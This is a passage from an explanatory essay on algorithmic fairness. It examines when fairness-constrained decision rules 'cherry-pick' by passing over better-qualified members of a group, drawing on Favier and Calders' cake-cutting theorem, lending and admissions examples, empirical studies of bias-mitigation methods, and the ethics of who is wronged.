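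Other proposals change the decision problem. Benger and Ligett report that Canetti and colleagues achieve sufficiency by letting the algorithm decline to decide some cases, which someone must then settle another way. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever the decision rule. It still uses a lottery to equalise error rates, but then adjusts what people stand to gain or lose from the decision so that precision can match as well.

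## How general is the result that optimal fair rules may cherry-pick?

The cases so far concern particular criteria, usually with profit as the goal. Favier and Calders (*Machine Learning*, 2025) prove more generally that, for a class of fairness statistics, there are groups and goals for which every optimal rule cherry-picks. Their proof relies on cake-cutting theory.

### Dividing applicants like a cake

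Cake-cutting theory studies how to divide a resource among players who value its parts differently. In Favier and Calders's example, the resource is farmland and the players are crops. A plot can be worth more to one crop than to another because crops need different soil and sunlight.

A decision rule divides applicants in a similar way, with the applicants as the cake and the labels "will repay" and "will default" as the players. An applicant with score p is worth p to "will repay" and 1 − p to "will default", because these are the probabilities that each label is correct. The table shows what group B from the lending example is worth to each label.

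| Part of group B | Worth to "will repay" | Worth to "will default" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 40 people at 0.6 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 people at 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 30 people at 0.1 | 3 | 27 |
| All | 40 | 60 |

A cut-off of 0.3 assigns the first two parts to "will repay" and the other two to "will default". This gives an expected 33 correct acceptances and 43 correct refusals. Dividing these numbers by the 100 people in the group gives ρ and η, the two coordinates used earlier to plot decision rules.

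Cake-cutting theory is usually about giving players fair shares. Favier and Calders use its geometry but not its ideas of fairness, since their players are labels, which have no claim to a fair share.

Favier and Calders show that every classification problem corresponds to a cake-cutting problem, and vice versa. A rule can give an applicant a 30 per cent chance of a loan, whereas a piece of cake goes to one player or another. To handle such lotteries, they treat each applicant as a strip of cake, 30 per cent of which goes to "will repay" in this example. They adapted the idea from Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, who linked cake-cutting to statistical decisions in 1951.

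Known theorems about dividing cakes then apply to decision rules. One is that the set of achievable results, which is convex because a coin toss can decide between rules, is also closed. The set therefore includes its edge, so a best rule exists, not just an endless series of slightly better ones.

Weller's theorem, from 1985, describes the efficient divisions, in which no player could get more without another getting less. Every efficient division has a set of weights, one per player, such that each piece goes to a player for whom its value divided by the weight is highest. (Extreme cases need a limit of such weights.) With two labels whose weights are w and 1 − w, the bank accepts an applicant if

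p/w > (1 − p)/(1 − w), which simplifies to p > w.

With two labels, an efficient rule is a threshold rule whose cut-off is the weight w. If w is 0.3, an applicant with a score of 0.6 has a weighted score of 2 for "will repay" and 0.57 for "will default", and so gets the loan.

Efficiency is less informative when there are more than two labels, because it counts correct decisions without distinguishing between kinds of error. Favier and Calders illustrate this with models that predict whether blood pressure is low, normal or high. One model can be right more often than another for all three labels and still make a dangerous mistake more often, such as predicting high pressure for people whose pressure is low. Favier and Calders therefore restrict their fairness results to two labels.

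### Recognising cherry-picking from two numbers

Theorem 6 of Favier and Calders shows that a rule cherry-picks in a group if and only if another rule for the same group would make more correct decisions of both kinds. A cherry-picking rule's point lies inside the group's region or on its lower left edge. The theorem ignores decisions about a negligible share of people.

The phrase "of both kinds" matters when some scores are exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the college admits all 80 women with scores of 0.9 or 0.6, plus eight with a score of 0. Refusing those eight would add correct refusals, but there are no more correct admissions to gain. The college wastes eight places but does not cherry-pick, because it has not passed over anyone with a higher score. If nobody's score is exactly 0 or 1, a rule avoids cherry-picking in a group exactly when it is efficient there.

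By the theorem, a rule cherry-picks if its point lies away from the upper right edge, so one can prove cherry-picking without looking at individual applicants.

### The theorem

Theorem 9 covers statistics that rise with every improvement in a rule, meaning any increase in η or ρ that does not lower the other. Precision and overall accuracy (η + ρ, the share of all decisions that are correct) both have this property. The true positive rate does not, because it stays the same when a bank correctly refuses more people.

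The theorem has three conditions:

- the statistic F rewards every improvement, varies smoothly with η and ρ, and changes only slightly when the group's region changes slightly;
- no single kind of person makes up a measurable share of the population;
- F does not have the same value for all efficient rules.

Under these conditions, one can divide the population into two groups and choose a measure of performance so that every optimal rule cherry-picks. As in Theorem 7, the optimal rules are those that maximise performance minus the gap in F between the groups.

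The third condition is easy to meet. Accuracy fails it only if everyone has a score of 0.5, and precision only if everyone has the same score. A statistic that failed it would measure only whether a rule is efficient. The gap between groups on such a statistic would be zero if the rule did not cherry-pick, but also if it cherry-picked equally badly in both groups. The second case contradicts Favier and Calders' claim that the gap would be zero only when the rule does not cherry-pick.

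The theorem doesn't apply to statistical parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates, because none of the statistics they compare rises with both true positives and true negatives. For these three criteria, thresholds are always good enough.

### An example with equal accuracy

When a bank has to make the same share of correct decisions in two groups, the most profitable way to do this can be to add errors in the group that has fewer. Suppose the bank gains 3 from a repaid loan and loses 7 on a default, so it breaks even at a score of 0.7. Among its older applicants, 60 per cent have a score of 0.8 and 40 per cent have 0.3. The bank lends to those with 0.8 and makes the correct decision for 76 per cent of older applicants, the highest accuracy any rule can reach for them.

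There are also 100 younger applicants: ten with a score of 0.9, ten with 0.3 and 80 with 0.1. Without a constraint, the bank lends to the ten who score 0.9 and makes 12 errors on average, so its accuracy is 88 per cent. Since it cannot do better for older applicants, it must make 12 more errors about younger ones to meet the constraint.

| Rule for younger applicants | Loans at 0.9 | Loans at 0.3 | Loans at 0.1 | Expected errors | Utility |
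|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Threshold rule | 10 | 10 | 10 | 24 | −80 |
| Keep the best ten, add some of the worst | 10 | 0 | 15 | 24 | −70 |
| Same chance for everyone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 24 | −33.3 |
| Best rule under equal accuracy | 0 | 0 | 5 | 24 | −30 |

The bank does best by refusing all ten of the strongest applicants and lending to five of the weakest. It cannot refuse everyone, as the college could in the earlier example, because that would still be right 80 per cent of the time, which is too accurate.

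The bank chooses the errors that cost it least. Refusing someone with a score of 0.9 gives up 2 and adds 0.8 errors, a cost of 2.5 per error. Lending to someone with a score of 0.1 costs 7.5 per error, and lending to someone with 0.3 costs 10, because that person is more likely to repay and spoil the intended error. When the bank needs errors badly enough to pay 7.5 for each, the total value of lending to someone with score p is

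10(p − 0.7) + 7.5(1 − 2p) = 0.5 − 5p.

This falls as the score rises, so the bank lends only at the bottom.

Statistical parity never has this effect. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) restates a known formula for a decision maker who wants to maximise accuracy under constraints of this linear kind:

accept if p ≥ 1/2 + (λ/2)·w.

Here λ is the weight on the fairness constraint, and w depends on the constraint and may differ from person to person. Under statistical parity, w is the same for everyone in a group, so it only moves the group's cut-off. Under equal accuracy, w depends on the score, and a large enough λ can reverse the order in which people are ranked.

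The example needs no special measure of performance. The bank applies the same gains and losses to everyone, and the result is the same whatever the sizes of the two groups. But the result depends on the bank having to be less accurate about younger applicants than it would be if it refused them all. If accuracy for older applicants had been 84 per cent, the bank would have refused five of the ten best younger applicants and made no bad loans, which only requires choosing among people with the same score. The condition is plausible, because refusing everyone is the right decision for nearly all members of a group in which few people have the outcome sought.

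### How the proof works

Favier and Calders prove Theorem 9 by constructing the two groups and the measure of performance.

1. They start with the statistic. Since F takes different values along the upper right edge of the population's region, it also takes every value in between. Some of these values occur at points inside the region too. Call one such point Q, chosen so that F rises there with both η and ρ.
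2. They then make a small group that is slightly harder to predict. They divide the scores into narrow bands and take the small group from the middle of each band. If scores are evenly spread between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, the people between 0.45 and 0.55 could form one group and the rest the other. Both groups have the same average score, but the first has less variation for a bank to use. Its region therefore lies just inside the other group's region.
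3. If the bands are narrow enough, Q is still inside the small group's region, and some threshold rule gives the large group the same value of F. A bank can then satisfy the constraint with that threshold in the large group and a rule at Q in the small one.
4. The measure of performance ranks this threshold rule highest for the large group. Among the small group's rules with the same value of F, it ranks Q highest. This is allowed because F rewards every improvement, so no rule with the same F is an improvement on another, and the measure can rank them in any order.
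5. Finally, they make the small group tiny and the weight on fairness very heavy. The decision maker then has to equalise F while keeping the large group's best rule, which leaves Q as the choice for the small group.

The result requires the groups to differ in predictability. If they had identical regions, the bank could use the large group's threshold rule for the small group, and that rule scores highest on the measure of performance.

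The last step seems less rigorous than the others. The theorem is about performance over the whole population, but the proof relies on how the measure ranks rules for the small group alone. As the small group shrinks, its results hardly affect the total, so the ranking for that group need not determine which rule it gets. The argument works if the decision maker evaluates each group separately and adds the results, weighted by group size. The examples with equal precision and equal accuracy do not depend on this step.

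### How often does it happen?

Theorem 9 shows that harmful combinations of groups and goals exist, but not how common they are. The groups in the proof come from sorting people by score, and real groups defined by sex or race need not resemble them. The performance measure is constructed only to make Q the best choice, and it may not match any real decision maker's goals.

Whether the optimal rule cherry-picks also depends on the weight given to fairness. Suppose the bank with younger and older applicants incurs a penalty for each percentage point of difference in accuracy, in the same units as the table. With a penalty below 2.5 per point, it keeps its original rule. Between 2.5 and 7.5, it refuses every younger applicant, which is harsh but not cherry-picking. Above 7.5, it cherry-picks by lending to the five weakest.

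Favier and Calders describe the reach of their result in different ways. In their paper's abstract, they write that optimised models "are often forced to cherry-pick to some degree", while in a shorter account they write that this may happen "under specific conditions", which is closer to what the theorem proves. In the paper's conclusion, they deny that every optimal fair rule cherry-picks, or that the problem arises for every pair of groups. They claim that, for a number of fairness measures, nothing guarantees that a decision maker can avoid cherry-picking, and that it is often hard to know in advance whether they can.

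They still expect it to happen "sufficiently often", because the proof requires a minority for which predictions are worse, and data on marginalised groups are often of lower quality.

Worse predictions for one group are not enough to make cherry-picking optimal, however. The two groups in the proof have the same base rate, and the condition that Zeng and colleagues found for equal precision always holds when base rates are equal. A bank maximizing ordinary profit would therefore use thresholds in both groups, however poorly it predicted repayment in the minority. The cherry-picking in the proof comes from the specially built measure of performance, whereas in the earlier examples with equal precision and ordinary profit, it came from a small group with a higher base rate.

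Poor data on a minority have a more direct effect under equal accuracy. If a bank cannot predict well for the minority, it has to add errors in the majority until its decisions are equally accurate for both groups. This gives Favier and Calders' expectation some support, but the people passed over would then belong to the majority. The bank could also often add the errors without cherry-picking, by making the majority's cut-off stricter or more lenient.

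Sufficiency is better evidence that the problem can arise with real groups and an ordinary goal. Theorem 9 does not cover sufficiency, which equalises two statistics, but Benger and Ligett analyse it with a similar picture. For each group, they plot the combinations of precision and false omission rate that a rule can achieve. A rule that satisfies sufficiency must lie where the groups' regions overlap, and the best one lies on the edge of the overlap. Typically, almost every point on that edge is inside one group's region, so a threshold cannot achieve it in that group.

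This is why the most accurate rule needed a lottery for white people on both the FICO and the COMPAS scores. Those lotteries follow the order of scores, so they are a milder form of cherry-picking than lending only to the weakest applicants.

The loss of accuracy can be small. When Benger and Ligett predicted income from Californian census data, their method lowered accuracy from 81.9 to 81.7 per cent and left only tiny gaps between men and women in precision and false omission rates. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* reports that on COMPAS and census income data, its lottery-based method approximately satisfied statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together while changing few decisions. But we can't tell from a small loss of accuracy or a small number of changed decisions which people are affected.

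No one seems to have rebutted or extended Theorem 9 yet. Favier and Calders call for research on how often cherry-picking occurs in practice and which fairness measures are most prone to it. They warn that such research would require almost perfect knowledge of people's true scores.

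## Do the methods used in practice reorder people within groups?

Several widely available bias mitigation methods change the order in which a model ranks people in the same group, and a few scramble it. The evidence comes from experiments on public or historical data, and most of these experiments compare a method's results with the original model's. No one seems to have documented cherry-picking in a system that makes real decisions.

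### Rankings before and after mitigation

In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) trained a neural network on each of five data sets and applied seven bias mitigation methods at their default settings. The data sets cover income in the United States (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS), occupations in the Netherlands (Dutch), the American bar exam (Law) and mathematics marks at two Portuguese schools (Student). The groups are racial groups in COMPAS and Law, and men and women in the other three data sets.

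They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of people in a group whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order reversed. Tau is 1 if the ranking is unchanged, 0 if as many pairs reversed as kept their order, and −1 if the ranking is completely reversed. Without ties, a tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten reversed.

Four of the seven methods produce new scores:

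- Learning Fair Representations re-encodes the data to remove information about the sensitive trait.
- Disparate Impact Remover adjusts people's attributes but keeps their order within each group.
- Adversarial Debiasing trains the model against a second model that tries to guess the trait.
- Meta Fair Classifier trains a model for a fairness measure that the user supplies.

The first number in each table cell is for the protected group (women in Adult and Dutch, African-American defendants in COMPAS, non-white students in Law, and male pupils in Student). The second is for everyone else.

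| Data set | Learning Fair Representations | Disparate Impact Remover | Adversarial Debiasing | Meta Fair Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.002 and 0.034 | 0.726 and 0.761 | 0.780 and 0.812 | 0.640 and 0.663 |
| COMPAS | 0.153 and 0.534 | 0.883 and 0.960 | 0.926 and 0.946 | 0.900 and 0.935 |
| Dutch | −0.007 and −0.004 | 0.991 and 0.991 | 0.812 and 0.913 | 0.850 and 0.786 |
| Law | 0.622 and 0.523 | 0.882 and 0.858 | 0.896 and 0.907 | −0.872 and −0.737 |
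| Student | 0.248 and 0.216 | 0.891 and 0.891 | 0.731 and 0.678 | 0.843 and 0.794 |

On the Adult data, Learning Fair Representations removed almost all of the original ranking within each sex. Using the new scores to identify women with high incomes would be no better than picking at random. Across men and women together, tau was still 0.318, so most of the ranking that remained was between the sexes, which is the information the method is meant to remove.

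The Meta Fair Classifier nearly reversed the ranking on the Law data, so a cut-off applied to its scores would work as a reversed threshold. The original network ranked a student who passed the bar above one who failed 88.2 per cent of the time, and the new model did so 12.2 per cent of the time. Goethals and colleagues take this as a sign of how random the effects can be, but a reversal this close to exact could instead come from a mix-up over which outcome counts as favourable. A demand for equal precision could also produce it, but the paper does not say which fairness measure the method used by default.

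Disparate Impact Remover reversed the order of about 14 per cent of the pairs of women in the Adult data. It is designed to preserve order, but it does so on each attribute separately, and a model trained on the adjusted attributes can still combine them differently.

Some of the milder reordering may have little to do with fairness, because models of similar accuracy often disagree about individuals. The comparison does not include the same network retrained without a mitigation method. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found that allowing models an error rate up to two percentage points above the best possible changed an average of 12 per cent of predictions on a German credit data set. Most of the people affected had scores near the cut-off.

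Reordering people within a group can also make the ranking more accurate. Goethals and colleagues measured ranking accuracy by the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. On the Adult data, where the outcome is a high income, Disparate Impact Remover raised this accuracy from 0.843 to 0.850 and Adversarial Debiasing raised it to 0.847. Accuracy also rose within each sex, where the two methods reversed between 9 and 14 per cent of the pairs. The original network, which the researchers had not tuned, was therefore an imperfect standard for judging the new order. But Learning Fair Representations lowered ranking accuracy in both groups on all five data sets. These figures take the recorded outcomes as correct. Reordering could also be justified if bias had distorted the order within a group.

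### Reordering that the correlation misses

The other three methods change only the decisions, not the scores, so their tau is 1 by construction. In two of them, the decisions follow the order of the scores within each group. Threshold Optimisation sets a cut-off for each group. Reject Option Classification changes the decisions where the model's predictions are least certain, which in these experiments also amounted to setting a cut-off for each group.

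Equalised Odds Postprocessing can accept people out of score order within a group. It uses the lottery of Hardt and colleagues, which ignores scores and put an expected 3,289 pairs out of order in the earlier example with group C. Tau would still be 1 because nobody's score had changed. Goethals and colleagues point out that the method can reject people with very high scores and accept people with very low ones, and that it may pick different people each time it runs.

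Tau can also exaggerate the problem, because it counts pairs in which both people get the same decision. If two applicants at the top of the list swap places and both get a loan, the stronger one has not been passed over.

### Who gets a different decision

Counting changed decisions avoids both difficulties but creates another, because mitigation methods also change how many people a model accepts. At a cut-off of 0.5, the original network accepted 24.7 per cent of people in the Adult data, Reject Option Classification accepted 39.3 per cent, and Learning Fair Representations accepted 0.5 per cent. Learning Fair Representations came close to statistical parity mainly because it refused nearly everyone. Goethals and colleagues argue that employers and lenders can usually accept only a roughly fixed number of people, so it makes more sense to compare the rankings first and set the cut-offs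 afterwards.

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained several methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness on five data sets, and recorded whose decisions each method changed from the original model's. Of the people whose decision at least one method changed, less than 9 per cent had it changed by every method. This is a strict measure, because one method leaving a person's decision unchanged is enough to exclude them from the overlap.

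They also ran each method ten times. On the Adult data, EGR, which trains a model under a fairness constraint, changed 18.9 per cent of decisions in an average run, but only 0.06 per cent of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. Setting a threshold for each group changed 8.6 per cent of decisions in an average run, and 8.5 per cent of people had their decision changed in all ten. Under EGR, therefore, whether a particular person gained or lost depended largely on chance.

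Some of the changes worked against statistical parity. In more than 37 per cent of the changes made by EGR on the Adult data, and 15 per cent of those made by Learning Fair Representations, the method refused a woman whom the original model had accepted or accepted a man whom it had refused. Krco and colleagues add that such changes may be side effects of keeping the model accurate.

These figures suggest reordering but do not establish it. If a method refuses a woman whom the original model accepted and accepts another whom the model refused, it reverses their original order, because the first woman scored above the cut-off and the second below it. But a method could also lower the acceptance rates of both sexes, and that of men by more, without swapping anyone within a group, and Krco and colleagues do not count the swaps.

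### Methods that cannot see the group

Some methods use group membership in training but not to make decisions, usually for legal reasons. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such a method can favour people who resemble members of the group it is meant to help but don't belong to it.

The first experiment used an invented hiring record of 2,000 people in which employers had hired purely on work experience. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men about 11. Women also had longer hair on average, which had played no part in hiring. A group-blind method trained on this record brought the hiring rates of men and women close together by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the original rule would have hired, and it hired some long-haired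 men whom the original rule would have rejected.

The second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues added discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. They trained one model without a fairness constraint and one with the group-blind method, and tested both on half of the applicants. The proportion of women differed between countries and fields of interest, so the rest of an applicant's file predicted their sex, but only slightly better than chance.

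The group-blind method rejected 43 applicants who would otherwise have been admitted. Five of them were women, all with records more typical of men. Many of those who gained a place were men with records more typical of women. The numbers are small, and most of the people affected were close to the cut-off, so the women passed over were probably not much stronger than the women admitted. But a measure intended to help women left these five worse off.

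The group-blind method also did less to equalise admission rates than separate thresholds for each group. It could raise the women's admission rate from 71.4 to at most 77.6 per cent of the men's. Separate thresholds reached 78.3 per cent with the same accuracy, and nearly 100 per cent with accuracy less than one point lower. On four of five public data sets, separate thresholds brought the ratio of acceptance rates to about 100 per cent and were no less accurate than the group-blind method, which reached only 69 to 85 per cent on three of those four. The tests on public data sets compared accuracy and acceptance rates, but did not count how many people the group-blind method put out of order.

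*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that, in the admissions case, the method favors applicants in fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman who enters a field with few women is then less likely to benefit, which could reinforce the imbalance.

Menon and Williamson's person-by-person cut-offs already implied that this could happen even under the best group-blind rule. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a similar result for predictions of a quantity, such as a salary, under statistical parity. The best fair prediction keeps the original order within each group if the predictor can use group membership. Otherwise, it generally breaks that order and relies on an estimate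 of each person's group. For yes-or-no decisions, they also found that the best fair rule may refuse a candidate when the standard is lenient but accept the same candidate when it is stricter.

A decision maker without data on group membership could guess each person's group and then apply a threshold to each guessed group. According to *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), this generally does not produce statistical parity between the real groups.

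### Quotas for several traits at once

Quotas for two traits can give a selector who wants the best people a reason to pass over the strongest members of a group, which a quota for one trait never does. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) gives an example with 12 candidates for a committee of four, which must have two men, two women and at least one white, one black and one Asian member.

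| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A: 99, B: 98 | E: 91, F: 91 | I: 87, J: 87 |
| Women | C: 96, D: 95 | G: 90, H: 89 | K: 86, L: 83 |

The highest-scoring committee is A, B, G and K, with 373 points. It leaves out the two best women (C and D), the two best black candidates (E and F) and the two best Asian candidates (I and J), but includes all the best men and the best white candidates. A committee of A, C, E and K has 372 points and includes the top woman and a top-scoring black candidate.

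Whether the first committee involves cherry-picking depends on what counts as a group. It does if the groups are women or black candidates, but not if they are combinations such as black women, because each member is then among the best in their own group. In tests on real data, Yang and colleagues found that diversity constraints could cause better candidates to be passed over much more in some groups than in others.

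### Without any fairness constraint

A model with a single cut-off and no fairness constraint can also pass over the better-qualified members of a group. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that this can happen when scores are calibrated for the population as a whole but not within each group.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants with a score of 0.4 and 100 with a score of 0.6, and that ten in each hundred belong to a minority.

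| Score | Majority applicants (of whom would repay) | Minority applicants (of whom would repay) | All (of whom would repay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90 (33) | 10 (7) | 100 (40) |
| 0.6 | 90 (56) | 10 (4) | 100 (60) |

The scores are right on average, since 40 per cent of the first hundred and 60 per cent of the second would repay. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the bank refuses the ten minority applicants who have a 70 per cent chance of repaying and lends to the ten who have a 40 per cent chance. If the bank knows who belongs to the minority, this fits the definition of cherry-picking, even though the bank has only applied the same cut-off to everyone's calibrated score.

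The theory in the earlier sections assumes this problem doesn't occur. To estimate how often it might occur in practice, Okati and colleagues used American census data on about 3.2 million people, with employment as a proxy for being qualified. They trained a model on 100,000 people, calibrated it on another 50,000 and sorted its scores into bins. They counted a person as at risk if members of the same group in some higher bin were less likely to be employed than those in the person's own bin.

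With 15 bins, more than 30 per cent of people without American citizenship were at risk, and almost nobody born in the United States was. Finer scores put more people at risk, even though they usually make a calibrated model more accurate. With ten bins or fewer, less than 5 per cent of the whole population was at risk, whether the researchers grouped people by citizenship, race, gender or disability, and with 40 bins the share was above 12 per cent.

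A person at risk loses a place to a weaker candidate only if the cut-off falls between their two bins. Finer bins also contain fewer members of a small group, so sampling error may explain some of the apparent reversals. Even so, the experiment means that disorder within a group is not enough to show that a fairness constraint caused it. Okati and colleagues also propose a way to correct the scores.

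### Systems in use

Most evidence on deployed systems consists of totals for whole groups. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city tested in 2023, used 15 data points to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city stated in the Dutch register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later examined the model with the city's help.

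The city wanted the share of people wrongly flagged for investigation to be the same in every group. This criterion depends on only one kind of correct decision, so by Favier and Calders' theorem, a separate threshold for each group would have been enough. The city instead reweighted past cases in the training data by applicants' nationality, and a model retrained on the reweighted data may rank people differently.

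In tests on earlier applications, the original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Reweighting nearly closed this gap but widened the one between full-time parents and everyone else. In the live pilot, Dutch applicants were instead more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city dropped the project. Because of data protection law, the city gave Lighthouse Reports only the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions in each group, which are not enough to tell whether the model flagged low-risk applicants but not higher-risk ones of the same nationality.

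Nobody outside Meta has the data to check whether its adjustment of housing advertisements reorders people within groups. In 2022 Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to bring the mix of people who see a housing advertisement closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Its system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for each user. The part that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid receives a summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap between the two mixes, but not the user's race or gender. This resembles the group-blind methods that Lipton and colleagues studied, so it might favour users who are typical of a group over others in that group.

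*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agreement counts how many times an advertisement is seen, not how many people see it. Showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the adjustment applied to one in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the adjustment reduced the racial gap from above 10 per cent to below it. It also reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8 per cent and raised the cost of reaching them by 12 per cent. The official reviewer receives only totals for each group. Imana and colleagues could measure how many people in a group saw an advertisement, but not whether those people were the ones most likely to be interested.

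Two recent tests outside live systems also compare groups only with one another, so they don't show whether the methods reorder people within a group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied eight mitigation methods to 32 prediction tasks and found that larger gains in fairness were associated with lower acceptance rates for the privileged group and higher rates for the other group. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried six methods on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, simulating a college that buys a model for predicting dropout and cannot alter it. They found that fairness measures could improve while a group's errors stayed the same or increased, and that two of the methods favoured groups that were already better off.

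More detailed records also would not show whether a bank had cherry-picked, because they record what happened to people, not how likely it was. In group C, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts 200 people, of whom 40 default, and refuses 200, of whom 40 would have repaid. There are therefore 1,600 pairs in which the bank chose a defaulter over someone who would have repaid, yet it never refused anyone with a higher score than a person it accepted. An investigator who found these pairs would need a reliable estimate of each person's score to tell bad luck from cherry-picking. In most real cases, nobody even knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

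## Who is wronged by cherry-picking, and is it ever acceptable?

When a bank cherry-picks, it most obviously wrongs the better-qualified applicant it refused. The weaker applicant it accepted, the rest of the applicants' group and the public may also have complaints. Some of these complaints hold even if nobody intended the pattern, and some apply just as much to threshold rules.

### The person passed over

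Fleisher considers it unfair for a college to choose minority applicants at random, particularly to the hard-working ones it turns away. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguishes comparative justice, which concerns whether one person gets worse treatment than another, from justice that concerns only whether each person gets what they deserve. Few applicants can claim to deserve a loan regardless of what happens to others. Those rejected through cherry-picking instead have a comparative complaint, which is that the bank gave a loan to someone in the same group with a weaker case.

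This complaint does not depend on intent. In the earlier example, a bank must reach equal precision in a large group and a small one. If the groups have 20,000 and 1,000 members, the most profitable rule refuses the 86 people in the small group who are most likely to repay. They lose their loans whether a prejudiced manager chose the rule or an optimiser found it. The optimiser's rule may even be harder to accept, since it refuses them for being likely to repay.

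Fleisher mentions accounts of fairness that require a decision maker to treat people in ways nobody could reasonably reject. The 86 could point out that ordinary thresholds would meet the same constraint and cost the bank less than 2 per cent of its profit. The bank could answer that thresholds would force it to refuse about 1,710 more people in the large group. Most of those people would default, but about 626 would repay, compared with 83 of the 86. Anyone who counts only repaid loans would side with the bank. But the bank would lend to both sets of people if there were no constraint, so their interests conflict only because of it.

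The number of pairs out of order overstates the number of people wronged. The staff's plan in the college story produced 320 such pairs, but if the college had only eight places to give, only eight of the 40 better candidates lost a place. If it could instead have lowered its cut-off to admit all 40, they all lost a place.

### The person accepted

A weak applicant who gets a loan or a college place may end up with a default on their record or debt from a course they didn't finish. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and −1 to one who defaults. A borrower with a score of 0.2 then loses 0.6 on average (0.2 − 0.8).

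Threshold rules can do the same harm. When the bank in the first lending example met statistical parity, it made 25 extra loans in group B in score order, and more than 20 of those borrowers would default. Cherry-picking can be worse, because the decision maker can pick people because they will fail. The college staff do this knowingly. An optimiser can produce the same result without anyone noticing, as in the equal accuracy example, where the bank lent to the five weakest younger applicants to produce the errors it needed to equalise accuracy.

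The person accepted, unlike the person passed over, can turn the offer down. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of success may want to accept, and has little to complain about if they knew the odds. A college that expects a student to fail and says nothing deprives the student of the chance to make that choice knowing the odds. The student's complaint therefore depends less on whether the college meant harm than on whether it knew, or should have known, the odds and didn't tell the student.

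### The group and the public

Favier and Calders worry that cherry-picking feeds prejudice. They imagine a company that tries to avoid age discrimination and deliberately hires the worse of two young candidates. A colleague who already thinks young people are lazy then sees the new employee underperform, and would take this as confirmation whether or not anyone had intended a bad hire. Favier and Calders do not test whether colleagues react this way.

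The effect on a group's record also depends on the constraint. Under statistical parity, if a college selects men carefully and women at random, more women will probably drop out. Equal precision requires men and women to have the same record, so the women in the college story do not look worse than men, but they lose the evidence that they were doing better.

A decision can also insult a group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes how the city of Jackson, Mississippi, was ordered to desegregate its public swimming pools and closed them all instead. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the city had shown that it preferred no pools to shared ones. This kind of insult depends on people's attitudes, and an optimiser has none, but a college might insult a group if it discovers that its model cherry-picks and keeps using it.

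The public's complaint is about what the college reports. Unequal precision is a sign that the college holds women to a stricter standard, and the staff's plan makes precision equal while keeping that standard. Parfit notes that people sometimes require equal shares only to guard against favouritism. Equal figures do not guard against it if the college can produce them by choosing bad candidates. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that researchers often report only the difference between two groups' figures, which hides who gained and who lost.

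Whether the college deceives anyone depends on what it knows. Favier and Calders point out that people may train a model that cherry-picks without realising it. A college that does this misleads the public innocently, but it becomes dishonest if it finds out and keeps publishing the same figure without explanation.

### Success, desert and need

A person who complains of being passed over assumes that a higher score gives a stronger claim, but a score only predicts success. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, compares two applicants with the same exam result, one of whom took the exam in a second language and so may be more able or have worked harder. Binns also argues that a college should not aim only for the students most likely to succeed, because success partly depends on things outside their control, such as whether their parents could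 pay for test preparation.

A college might therefore admit a woman who had no tutor and a score of 0.65 over one who had private tutors and a score of 0.70. A charity might lend to a poor farmer before a richer one who is more likely to repay. Both are cherry-picking, because the definition refers only to scores. But the college and the charity can give the person they refuse a reason that concerns the applicants themselves and that they can apply to everyone. The bank that turns away 86 good borrowers has no such reason, because it refuses them for their effect on a group average.

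Fleisher adds that oppression affects who acquires merit, so a method that rewards merit is likely to reproduce existing bias. This is a reason to question how scores rank people within a group, but it does not justify whatever ranking an optimiser produces.

### When bias has changed the order

If bias has put people in the wrong order, changing the order can correct an injustice. Goethals and colleagues prove a theorem about when this is necessary. They give each person two probabilities of having the outcome. The fair probability, q(x), is what it would be without bias. The recorded score, S(x), is the best prediction that a model can make from biased data. The best fair rules accept everyone with a value of q above some common cut-off. The theorem states that one can reproduce all of these rules by setting a threshold on S for each group if and only if, for any two people x and x′ in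 the same group,

if q(x) ≤ q(x′), then S(x) ≤ S(x′).

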